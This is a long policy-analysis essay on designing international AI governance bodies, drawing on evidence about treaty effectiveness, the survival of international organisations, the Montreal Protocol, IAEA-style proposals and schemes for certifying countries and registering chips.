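One way to reduce the problem is to compare members with non-members that were about equally likely to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu did this for the NPT in 2016. They used each country's known characteristics to estimate its chance of ratifying the treaty in a given year, then matched members with similar non-members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. These figures are predictions from a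 statistical model, not observed rates.

The gap is large, but earlier results were less clear. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu's method is better than a simple comparison, but they could match countries only on what they could observe. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that, so two countries that look alike in the data may have different intentions.

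The CSIS essay divides countries that joined the treaty into three groups: those that never wanted nuclear weapons, those that wanted them but joined under pressure, and those whose later leaders regretted joining. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but the data do not show which countries belong to them. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This is reassuring, but differences that large remain possible.

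A second essay, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is encouraging, but India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs without joining, as the selection problem would lead us to expect.

Another approach compares the same places before and after a treaty. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used the earlier trend in cigarette consumption to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, which governments adopted in 2003. Consumption was already falling worldwide, and the study found no significant change in the rate of decline. Because the study looked at all countries together, its result did not depend on which ones had joined. But other influences on smoking around 2003, such as rising incomes in Asia, could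 have hidden a benefit from the treaty.

The timing of a treaty's effects is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Hoffman and his colleagues found the largest effects when governments signed, much smaller ones at ratification and none when the treaty took effect. They suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than legal duties do. But a new government with different priorities could also sign the treaty and, in the same year, change a policy it would have changed anyway.

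### Agencies that close and agencies that stall

A treaty that depends on inspections or loans needs an agency that keeps working. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Some closed by agreement, some ended in wars between their members, and others ran out of money or work.

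Security organisations were more likely than average to disappear, while technical and scientific ones were less likely. Governments often replaced technical bodies with new ones that did similar work, so closing did not always mean failure. Organisations with worldwide membership and several functions also lasted longer, probably because they could move to other work when one task became less important. An AI agency is therefore difficult to design, because Hoffman's team found that smaller negotiations tended to produce more effective treaties, but an organisation with a larger and more varied membership has a better chance of surviving.

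Survival is a low standard, because an organisation can keep an office and hold meetings without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that tried to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She used a standard economic model to predict members' trade from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. She called an organisation a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than predicted. About 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

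The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, became dormant four months after five North African governments founded it. It held meetings until 1994, and its members did not all meet again until 2012. Gray found nearly half of these organisations stagnant or dead, even though Hoffman's team found treaties most effective in trade. The findings probably differ because researchers mostly evaluate important agreements such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, while Gray included many little-known ones.

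Gray's test also has weaknesses. Its model reflects average trade, so some groups of countries will fall below the prediction however well their organisations work. The test also misses organisations that turn to work other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little for trade, but many observers regard its peacekeeping arrangements as the most effective in Africa. In a policy brief for the United Nations University in August 2026, Gray includes change as a separate category, alongside life, stagnation and decline or death. She recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past before deciding that it is in crisis.

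Gray attributes the difference between live organisations and zombies to the live ones attracting good staff and letting them make decisions. CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation, put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the country's prime minister. Guyana was fairly prosperous then, but it later became poorer and more violent, and CARICOM had trouble filling senior posts. An AI agency would have to recruit from the same small group of engineers as the companies it inspected. Lilienthal's group had a similar worry about inspectors in 1946.

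Losing a powerful member can also weaken an agency, but does not always. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, while the exit of a dominant regional power can lead the remaining members to reform it.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful treaty outside trade and finance. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. *Lessons for COP30*, an article critical of most environmental treaties, credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

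The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then to stop selling to them, and to restrict trade in products that contained the chemicals. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers as more of its trading partners joined. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government had to begin alone.

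Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed to create a fund for them. If converting a refrigerator factory cost $2 million more than keeping the old equipment, the fund could pay the difference. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after arguing that richer countries should help with these costs. The fund gave governments the kind of help that Chayes and Chayes recommended, and the trade limits were the kind of penalty that Downs and his colleagues thought a demanding treaty would need.

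Substitutes made both measures affordable. The American company DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It expected to sell the replacements, and a worldwide restriction on CFCs would create a market for them.

The selection problem applies here too. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFCs looked much like what countries would have made voluntarily. That is plausible for the United States, where the expected savings from preventing skin cancer far exceeded the cost of replacing the chemicals. It is less convincing for China and India, which were using more CFCs and joined the treaty after being promised money.

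Scientists could also check the results by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, although the treaty's members were supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Using other measurements, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

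AI meets some of the conditions for a similar trade penalty. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that manufacture them, so those countries could refuse to sell to any country that stayed out of a treaty. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, but China cannot end those restrictions by joining a treaty, whereas a country facing trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol could end them by joining. A ban on trade in AI models would be harder to enforce than a ban on trade in gas cylinders, because anyone with a model can copy it and send it over the internet.

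No fund pays poorer countries to comply with limits on AI. A government that gives up a more capable model for safety reasons also has no good substitute, because a weaker model cannot fully replace it. A large data centre is easy to see and uses a lot of electricity, but neither its appearance nor its electricity use shows what the computers are doing.

The comparison is more favourable for one part of biotechnology, the sale of made-to-order DNA. An honest laboratory loses little by buying from a supplier that screens its orders, so screened DNA is a good substitute for unscreened DNA. Importing countries could refuse DNA from suppliers that do not screen, and a fund could pay for software and staff in poorer countries. But a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine could avoid the restriction, and atmospheric measurements would not detect this.

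*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* favours a binding treaty on screening, but suggests that governments could instead agree that screening is already required by the Biological Weapons Convention and by Resolution 1540, a Security Council decision on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The paper says even this agreement would probably be difficult in the present political climate.

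### Do agencies arrive too late?

Even a well-designed agency may be of little use if the technology has changed by the time it opens. The table gives the time between a public proposal and the start of work for four cases. The last column shows what a model that cost $100 million to train at the time of the proposal would cost to train when work began, if training costs fell tenfold every two years throughout, the rate Ho and colleagues cited.

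| Body or agreement | Proposal | Start of work | Time taken | Cost of the $100 million model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | $1.5 million |
| International Energy Agency | December 1973 | November 1974 | 11 months | $35 million |
| Financial Action Task Force | July 1989 | April 1990, first standards | 9 months | $42 million |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | November 2020 | Text adopted May 2025, not yet in force | 4 years 6 months to a text | $0.6 million |

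If an AI agency took as long to found as the IAEA, then by the time it opened, a rule written for the few companies able to spend $100 million on a model would need to cover anyone able to spend $1.5 million. Even this understates the delay, because the IAEA's inspections covered much less before the NPT. Such delay is therefore a strong objection to treaties that write technical limits into their text and need many countries to ratify them.

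Governments can act much faster in a crisis. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies to the United States and some of its allies. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, proposed joint action that December, and 16 countries founded the International Energy Agency within a year. Its members promised to hold emergency stocks of oil and share supplies in a severe shortage. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took six months to negotiate a treaty on reporting such accidents and bring it into force.

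A crisis alone is not enough to make countries set up international agreements or bodies quickly. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but governments took four and a half years to agree on the text of the Pandemic Agreement, and they left a difficult part about sharing dangerous germs for later. The International Energy Agency had the advantage of a small, mostly rich membership with a common interest, and it could use the offices and legal framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began with the G7, eight other countries and the European Commission, and did not need a treaty.

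Neither body needed its main opponents to join. Oil importers could store oil without the exporters' consent, and friendly governments could similarly share AI test results or reserve computing power for emergencies. They could not use such a group to verify that a rival outside it had stopped training a dangerous model. Verification would require the rival's agreement, which is likely to take longer, as it did with the atomic bomb.

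An agency can also make decisions faster than its founders did. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a large majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without waiting for every country to ratify the change. They first planned to halve the use of the main CFCs, and by 1992 had agreed to end it in richer countries by 1996. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure to revise a limit on training compute, if the leading AI powers accepted that others might outvote them.

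Preparation can also shorten the first stage. The diplomats who wrote the Chernobyl treaty in 1986 already had voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents to work from, which the IAEA had published the year before.

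## Proposals for a world AI organisation, 2018 to 2024

Proposals for an international body to control AI predate the chatbots that made them popular. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes a 2013 proposal by Wilson for a treaty on emerging technologies. If experts found reasonable grounds for concern about a line of research, governments would have had to regulate or suspend it. *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chidambaram, 2017) proposed a single international regulator for all applications of AI.

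### A modest forum or a strong centre

In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi, a lawyer, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. It would start as an informal forum in a neutral country and issue non-binding recommendations, which lawyers call soft law. A rule is soft if it is vague, if it does not bind anyone, or if no outside body has authority to interpret it. A promise to "test AI responsibly" is soft in all three ways. A treaty would be hard law if it required tests for every model above a stated size and let a court settle disputes.

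*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020), a later version of the proposal, discusses whether rules should be binding or non-binding. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought AI would eventually need binding rules, because violations are hard to detect and governments would gain from cheating. But in 2020 nobody could say precisely what the rules should be, and governments were unlikely to let a new organisation make decisions that affected their weapons. They therefore wanted governments to begin talking before writing their own AI laws, which would be politically difficult to withdraw. Members could add courts and penalties later if they agreed on them.

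The plan postpones its hardest step, which is giving the organisation stronger powers. The IAEA gained such powers only after its inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and many trade organisations that began as modest forums remained so. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also conceded that a new organisation might be unnecessary, since UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had begun work on AI. France and Canada had proposed a scientific panel on AI in 2018. The G7 rejected it in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, where the panel became the Global Partnership on AI.

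Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether a single organisation should govern AI. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade governance, for example, is more centralised than environmental governance, because most trade rules fall under the WTO while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body has more authority. Cihon and colleagues note that the WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate treaties can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Its members did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until almost thirty years after the original treaty.

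The WTO example supports centralisation less than it first appears to. Trade penalties helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, and governments agreed on them before the WTO existed. If later negotiators gave up such penalties to avoid a conflict with the WTO, then the WTO's strength weakened other institutions.

Centralisation can also save money. Suppose eight AI bodies each meet twice a year, and sending a delegate to a meeting costs $10,000. A small country would spend $160,000 a year to attend every meeting, but $20,000 if a single body did the same work in two meetings. Eight bodies would also compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

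But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent, although that round covered much more than tariffs. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments.

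A central body can also be rigid after it opens. Lobbyists need to influence only one organisation, although rich companies and countries can afford to lobby several. If a flagship AI organisation failed publicly, governments might be reluctant to try again, and if it survived without achieving much, it could block something better. Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralised system is safer because it fails completely only if all its parts fail at once.

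Having several bodies is more reassuring if they can do one another's work. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of failing. If any one of them could do the whole job, the work would stop only if all five failed, a chance of about 0.03 per cent. If each did work that the others could not, some of it would stop if any one failed, a chance of 67 per cent. AI bodies would probably be closer to the second case, since a scientific panel cannot take over inspecting data centres.

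A central organisation also risks a weak compromise. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the treaty for every other country, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues think a central AI body would likewise have to limit its membership to keep strict rules, or relax its rules to attract more members. Separate agreements would let a great power accept some limits, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons, without accepting all of them.

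"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" concludes that how an institution is designed matters more than whether it is centralised, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. One remedy it mentions is a sunset clause, which closes an institution on a fixed date unless its members renew it. This makes a bad institution easier to end, but it also lets opponents of a good one stop it by withholding their agreement. The World Bank's climate finance goal ended in much this way in 2026.

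### An IAEA for superintelligence and a board for emergencies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and proposals multiplied in the following months. On 22 May 2023 three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. According to Klein and Patrick, the agency would cover companies and governments whose AI projects passed a capability threshold. It could inspect their systems, demand audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea in June.

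The threshold would spare small developers, but it would be hard to define. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they can measure a model's capabilities only by testing it, usually after a company has built it. A limit on training compute is easier to check in advance, but developers keep getting more from the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit would miss a growing share of dangerous models. The proposal also came from people who ran a company that the agency would inspect. They knew the technology well but had an interest in where the threshold fell.

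A few months later, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman, who by then ran another AI company, Inflection AI, proposed at least three international bodies in *The AI power paradox* (2023). A scientific body would advise governments on AI's capabilities and risks. Another would help the United States and China avoid an arms race, with a third party monitoring advanced chips and data centres. The last, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would try to prevent AI crises and respond to those that occurred.

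Bremmer and Suleyman took the idea for this board from the Financial Stability Board, which G20 governments set up in April 2009, during the financial crisis. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on how to address them. Klein and Patrick describe it as an informal arrangement that depends on a memorandum of understanding, while the Bank for International Settlements provides its offices and money. National authorities, not the board, decide whether to close a bank.

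Unlike the body it is modelled on, the Geotechnology Stability Board could remove an extremely dangerous AI model that somebody had put online, or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this would be a form of censorship. They also mention that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its release in March 2023, which gives reason to doubt that removal would work. An order to a website would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. It could still slow the spread of a model and stop large computing companies from running it, which might give others time to prepare.

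Bremmer and Suleyman propose that companies sign the agreements alongside states, although states would keep the final say. They argue that rules will fail without the firms that control the technology. Involving companies is sensible for technical advice and for cooperation in a crisis, but a company that signs an agreement may also expect a say in the rules that bind it. Bremmer and Suleyman recognise the danger of regulatory capture and leave governments to guard against it.

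In *The Coming Wave*, published a few weeks later, Suleyman and Bhaskar proposed an AI Audit Authority that would establish how large the leading models were and whether they had crossed capability thresholds, such as being able to improve themselves. Governments would have to concede less to a body that only reports its findings than to one that can punish, but the auditors would still need access to the models. If access were voluntary, a company could refuse when it had the most to hide, though the refusal would itself be a warning.

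### Four models, then seven

Researchers began sorting these proposals by function. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions and gave reasons to doubt each one.

A proposed Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and benefits, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. But there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI than on climate change, where a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Members from many countries might find little to agree on, but if the panel were smaller, other countries might not trust its conclusions.

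An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would write safety standards, help national regulators apply them and perhaps check whether they had done so. Ho and colleagues doubted that it could update its standards fast enough, or that it could easily decide which systems to cover. Billions of people already used some form of AI, and the most advanced model of one year could be widely available the next.

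A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI for countries that private companies serve badly. It would resemble Gavi, an international partnership that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. But a country with unreliable electricity and few trained engineers might gain little from the AI, and some recipients could misuse general-purpose models. Ho and colleagues suggested making access conditional on accepting safety rules, which would also give countries a reason to join the wider system.

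The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to study how to make advanced models safer. The project might draw those researchers away from the companies where their knowledge was most useful, so Ho and colleagues suggested letting people work for both. Some studies only require sending questions to a model, while others require its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which let anyone who copies them run the model.

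In September 2023, Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models. They counted only proposals for new institutions, but many writers would rather extend international law, adapt existing UN agencies or rely on national laws that affect companies abroad. The count therefore measures how popular new institutions were as a subject, not how many experts preferred them.

The table matches the seven models to precedents from the review. Its last two columns show the power each model would need and where an arbiter, a lender of last resort or a system for coordinating licensing would fit.

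| Model | What it would do | Precedent | Power it needs | Where the three functions fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assess what experts know | IPCC | Access to company data | None |
| Political consensus | Negotiate shared principles | OECD, G7 | Ability to bring governments together | None |
| Policy coordination | Set common standards and check national rules | ICAO, Financial Action Task Force | Authority to write standards and audit regulators | Licensing coordination |
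| Enforcement | Inspect and restrict dangerous work | IAEA | Right of entry, authority to find violations, penalties | Arbiter |
| Emergency response | Give warnings and coordinate action | Financial Stability Board | Rapid reports, plus money or computing power to lend | Lender of last resort |
| Joint research | Study or build AI together | CERN | Funds, computers and staff | None |
| Sharing benefits | Supply AI to countries that lack it | Gavi, IAEA fuel bank | Funds and control over who receives models | Lender of last resort, if it keeps a reserve |

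The most developed proposals were for coordinating licensing. Ho and colleagues explained how an international body could set standards while national regulators applied them, and Trager and colleagues designed a system for certifying whole countries. Many writers also proposed ways to enforce rules, but most concentrated on inspection and wrote less about who would judge a disputed result.

Under Gutierrez's plan for an arbiter, which Maas and Villalobos summarise, officials could issue an alert about a dangerous AI system, similar to the notices Interpol sends to its members. A developer or a member state could contest the alert before an arbitration board. At the WTO, by contrast, a company must persuade a government to bring its case. Nemitz suggested an international court based on the institutions that apply the law of the sea.

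The lender of last resort was the least developed of the three. In their review, Maas and Villalobos found few proposals for emergency response. Bremmer and Suleyman's board would pool expertise and resources, but their essay does not describe a stock of computing power or a fund that a country could draw on in a crisis. The review lists the World Bank and the IMF among examples that writers on AI had neglected, but it focuses mainly on how they use loan conditions to influence national policy rather than on emergency lending.

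Lenders can attach conditions more easily when borrowers cannot borrow elsewhere. Stafford and Trager argue that a country far behind in AI may agree not to race if the leader shares the technology, because the country would probably lose the race anyway. Klein and Patrick warn that if the United States demands strict safeguards in return for advanced AI, a government may turn to China for a similar product with fewer conditions. The bargain therefore needs either one clear leader or an agreement among the leaders on what to demand.

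### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

European governments share CERN's costs, and the laboratory publishes its scientific results. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" agree on sharing costs but disagree on most other points.

Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, proposed an open collaboration in which data and knowledge move freely. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, called for a publicly overseen computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Charlotte Stix preferred a small European headquarters, with most of the research done in a network of existing laboratories. These designs would help researchers outside the largest companies but would not restrict what companies could build.

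Ho and colleagues modelled their proposed AI Safety Project on CERN, though it would be less open. It would compartmentalise some information and review research before publication, because a method for finding a model's weaknesses could also help someone exploit them. Companies and charities could take part as well as governments.

Maas and Villalobos describe Andrea Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only facility in the world that could develop advanced AI. Governments would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of compute, and the consortium would share a discovery only after showing that it was safe.

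MAGIC has more in common with the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than with CERN. Physicists can build a particle accelerator elsewhere without CERN's permission, and CERN has no inspectors to stop them. A government that joined a "CERN for AI" to get cheap computing for its universities would be making a very different commitment if the project became a monopoly. Daniel Dewey also considered a project with a monopoly on dangerous AI development, and acknowledged that it might be politically impossible.

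A single large project may also be poorly suited to AI safety. Kaushik and Korda point out that the Manhattan Project had one clear goal, while researchers disagree about what making AI safe would mean and how to do it. This disagreement is a good reason not to expect a quick solution from one laboratory, but it is a weaker objection to a shared computing centre, where many teams could test different ideas.

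### The case for several bodies

By March 2024, Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex of overlapping institutions instead, and gave three reasons why it would suit AI. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, from scientific assessment to military use. They can choose different members for different tasks, inviting nearly every country to discuss access to AI but only a few to discuss a sensitive security problem. They can also begin with voluntary agreements, since a treaty might take years.

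Many separate bodies already share the work of climate policy. The IPCC assesses the science, governments negotiate under a UN convention, separate funds pay for projects in poorer countries, and groups of cities and companies make their own commitments. Klein and Patrick see the governance of cyberspace as a warning, because disagreements among the major powers have left its rules badly fragmented.

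They admit that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work. It also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to agree with it. China could support one set of standards, for example, while Western countries wrote another. Shared principles might reduce such conflicts, but the countries most likely to disagree about standards would first have to agree on the principles.

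Bodies with different purposes could also work against each other, as the ozone and climate treaties did over hydrofluorocarbons. For example, a development fund might pay for a large data centre in a poorer country while a security body tries to limit exports of the chips it needs. Neither body could overrule the other, but someone would still have to decide whether the data centre should open. Supporters of a central organisation wanted to solve this problem.

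Klein and Patrick's argument is more convincing as a forecast than as a complete design. They predicted that a scientific body would come first because it was relatively technical, which proved right when the UN General Assembly created a panel in 2025. They expected common standards to take longer and broad agreement on security to be hardest.

### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons fail?

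Many proposals for enforcement refer to the IAEA, but critics object that AI is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to help. Software is easy to copy, private companies develop most of it, and people use it for thousands of harmless purposes. Governments saw in 1945 what an atomic bomb could do, whereas experts still disagree about the worst dangers of AI. Kaushik and Korda compare regulating AI as a whole to regulating the idea of nuclear fission.

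Safeguards based on inventories could miss the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. Stealing plutonium, by contrast, reduces a plant's stock, so inspectors have a chance of noticing the loss in the accounts.

Defenders of the comparison reply that AI does depend on one scarce material, the advanced chips used to train the largest models. Klein and Patrick report that more than 90 per cent of specialised AI chips come from the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verification could be no harder than it has been for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

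The reply is persuasive about training but weaker about what happens afterwards. A company might train a model on 50,000 chips, in a data centre that is difficult to hide, and then run a copy on eight chips, which can fit in a single server. Chips also give off no radiation that might help inspectors find them. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, acknowledge this difficulty and also that releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

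Controlling chips requires cooperation between rivals. The United States and China are both among the main suppliers, so a group that excluded China would give it more reason to build its own supply chain.

Others object that the IAEA developed too slowly to be a good model. It took four years to adopt its first safeguards document and 40 to gain its broader powers. Founders could give an AI agency similarly broad powers from the start, but they would have to persuade governments to accept intrusive inspections without a prior failure like the one in Iraq.

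Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ. She says it gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, helps them learn from plans that failed and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that an IAEA for AI would work. Hatz reports that most studies that consider the idea stress its limits.

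The criticism is strongest against plans to count models as the IAEA counts plutonium. It is much weaker against other parts of the IAEA's design, such as inspecting large facilities or having a board that can find a violation without any member having a veto. Stewart suggests borrowing from a different part of the agency's work, in which experts visit a country planning a nuclear programme and assess whether its regulators are ready. An AI agency could do the same without keeping an inventory of models.

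### Could a world body have too much power?

An agency that could stop dangerous AI might itself be dangerous. Turchin and colleagues proposed a control agency that they considered "functionally equivalent to a world government" for containing AI. Nindler's proposal would allow the UN Security Council to authorise force in extreme cases. Under the MAGIC plan, one organisation would hold the world's most capable AI, and nobody else could legally build a rival.

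Howard objects that limiting access to advanced AI would mostly benefit the companies that already have it and criminals willing to steal it, while everyone else would be less able to check what those companies were doing or to defend themselves. Ho and colleagues note that a small group of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to persuade others to join once it has written the rules without them.

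Supporters can answer that power over AI is already concentrated. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what the leading models can do and who may use them. A fair test would therefore compare an international body with those companies and their governments, not with a world in which nobody has power over AI. But this concentration is a better argument for auditing the companies than for replacing them with a monopoly, which would leave even fewer people in control.

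Designers can also limit what a new body may do. Chesterman's proposed agency would have a narrow mandate, focused on autonomous weapons and systems that people might be unable to control, and would escalate penalties gradually. Whitfield suggested a parliamentary assembly to supervise an AI inspectorate, and Gutierrez's arbitration board would let developers challenge a decision. Dividing the work among several bodies would also help, since an auditor with no models of its own could not misuse them.

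Such protections may be too slow in an emergency. If a board needed three months to hear an appeal before removing a dangerous model, thousands of people could copy it first. The board could instead remove the model at once and hear the appeal afterwards, since it could restore a model removed by mistake but could not recall copies of a dangerous one. But officials could abuse this argument to suppress a harmless model that embarrassed a government, so a removal order should lapse unless independent judges soon confirm it.

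A monopoly is harder to make safe in this way. Judges might order a consortium to release a discovery or dismiss its director, but they would depend on governments to enforce the order. If the consortium's AI gave its leaders a large enough military or economic advantage, those governments might no longer be able to enforce it.

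## Designs for coordinating national AI licences, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, several researchers worked out in detail how governments might license frontier AI developers under common rules. Some wanted only minimum safety standards for civilian AI, while others wanted to stop companies from training more capable models. Most of their designs rely on government control of advanced chips.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

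*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave them to license companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators and leaves them to license airlines. Governments would agree on minimum standards, then each country would write them into law and set up a regulator. The IAIO would check whether the law met the standards and whether the regulator could enforce it.

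A company would need a licence from its national regulator to develop or release any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) as an example of a limit. The company would also need a general developer licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

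A Canadian company that wanted to train a large model would first tell the Canadian regulator what data, hardware and methods it planned to use. The company or an outside tester would assess the risks, and the regulator would check that the training took place on the declared hardware, then set rules for access to the finished model. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge the regulator's work and would not need to enter the company's premises. A smaller country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead of paying for its own expert agency.

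Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. Certified countries would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries advanced chips or models. In the strictest version, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws contained these restrictions. Punishing a rule-breaker would then be the default, and governments would need political will to avoid it rather than to impose it.

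The import restrictions would be harder to apply than aviation bans, because airport staff can see which airline's aircraft has landed, while a customs officer cannot see which model wrote part of an accounting program. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because they expect military limits to take longer. A government could therefore train, under military authority, a model that its civilian regulator would have refused to license.

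### When a country gains by joining

A hypothetical country makes $2 billion a year in profit by exporting products that use AI, half of it from sales to certified countries. Meeting the IAIO's standards would cost it $300 million a year, and access to certified countries' chips is worth $600 million a year. Under the strictest version, joining would also end its sales to uncertified countries.

The country is $300 million better off if it joins. If it stays out, it loses $1 billion in sales to members and $600 million from having no chips, a total of $1.6 billion. If it joins, it pays $300 million for regulation and loses $1 billion in sales to non-members, a total of $1.3 billion.

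If one large chip supplier refuses to join and sells to anyone, the country can get its chips without a certificate. Staying out then costs only $1 billion, while joining still costs $1.3 billion, so the country stays out.

Losing a large importer can have the same effect. If every chip supplier belongs but a major market leaves, members might account for only 40 per cent of the country's export profits. Staying out would then cost the country $1.4 billion and staying in $1.5 billion, so it would leave. Membership would then become less valuable for the remaining members. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. A looser agreement that let members choose their own trade restrictions would be cheaper to join, but countries might lose little by ignoring it.

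Certification might not guarantee access to chips either. Trager and colleagues expect exporters to apply other tests, since existing chip controls also reflect political rivalry. If the country in the original example had a 50% chance of getting chips after joining, the expected loss of $300 million would cancel its whole gain. A government that wants others to join would therefore have to give up some of its freedom to refuse them chips.

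### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four linked institutions. National regulators would oversee the largest training runs, and an International AI Agency would help align their rules and check that countries applied them. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would also run a joint frontier training project, which might eventually absorb the separate ones.

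National regulation would become stricter in stages. Companies would at first tell the government about large training runs, and later have to show before each run that the risks were acceptable. They would have to protect their models from theft, and data centres would report how customers used their chips. Regulators could eventually block the release of a model that had failed independent tests.

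The Secure Chips Agreement would start with a register that gave each advanced chip a unique number. Sellers would record every change of owner, and auditors would visit randomly chosen chips to confirm their registered locations. Later chips might contain features to help with these checks. These rules would be easier to enforce at a border than a ban on products made with AI, because officials can identify a chip.

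Random audits are good at finding large diversions. If a buyer of 10,000 chips has secretly moved 500, auditors who look for 60 chips chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the buyer has moved only ten, the chance is about 6 per cent. A register can therefore make it hard to hide a large data centre, but not a small one.

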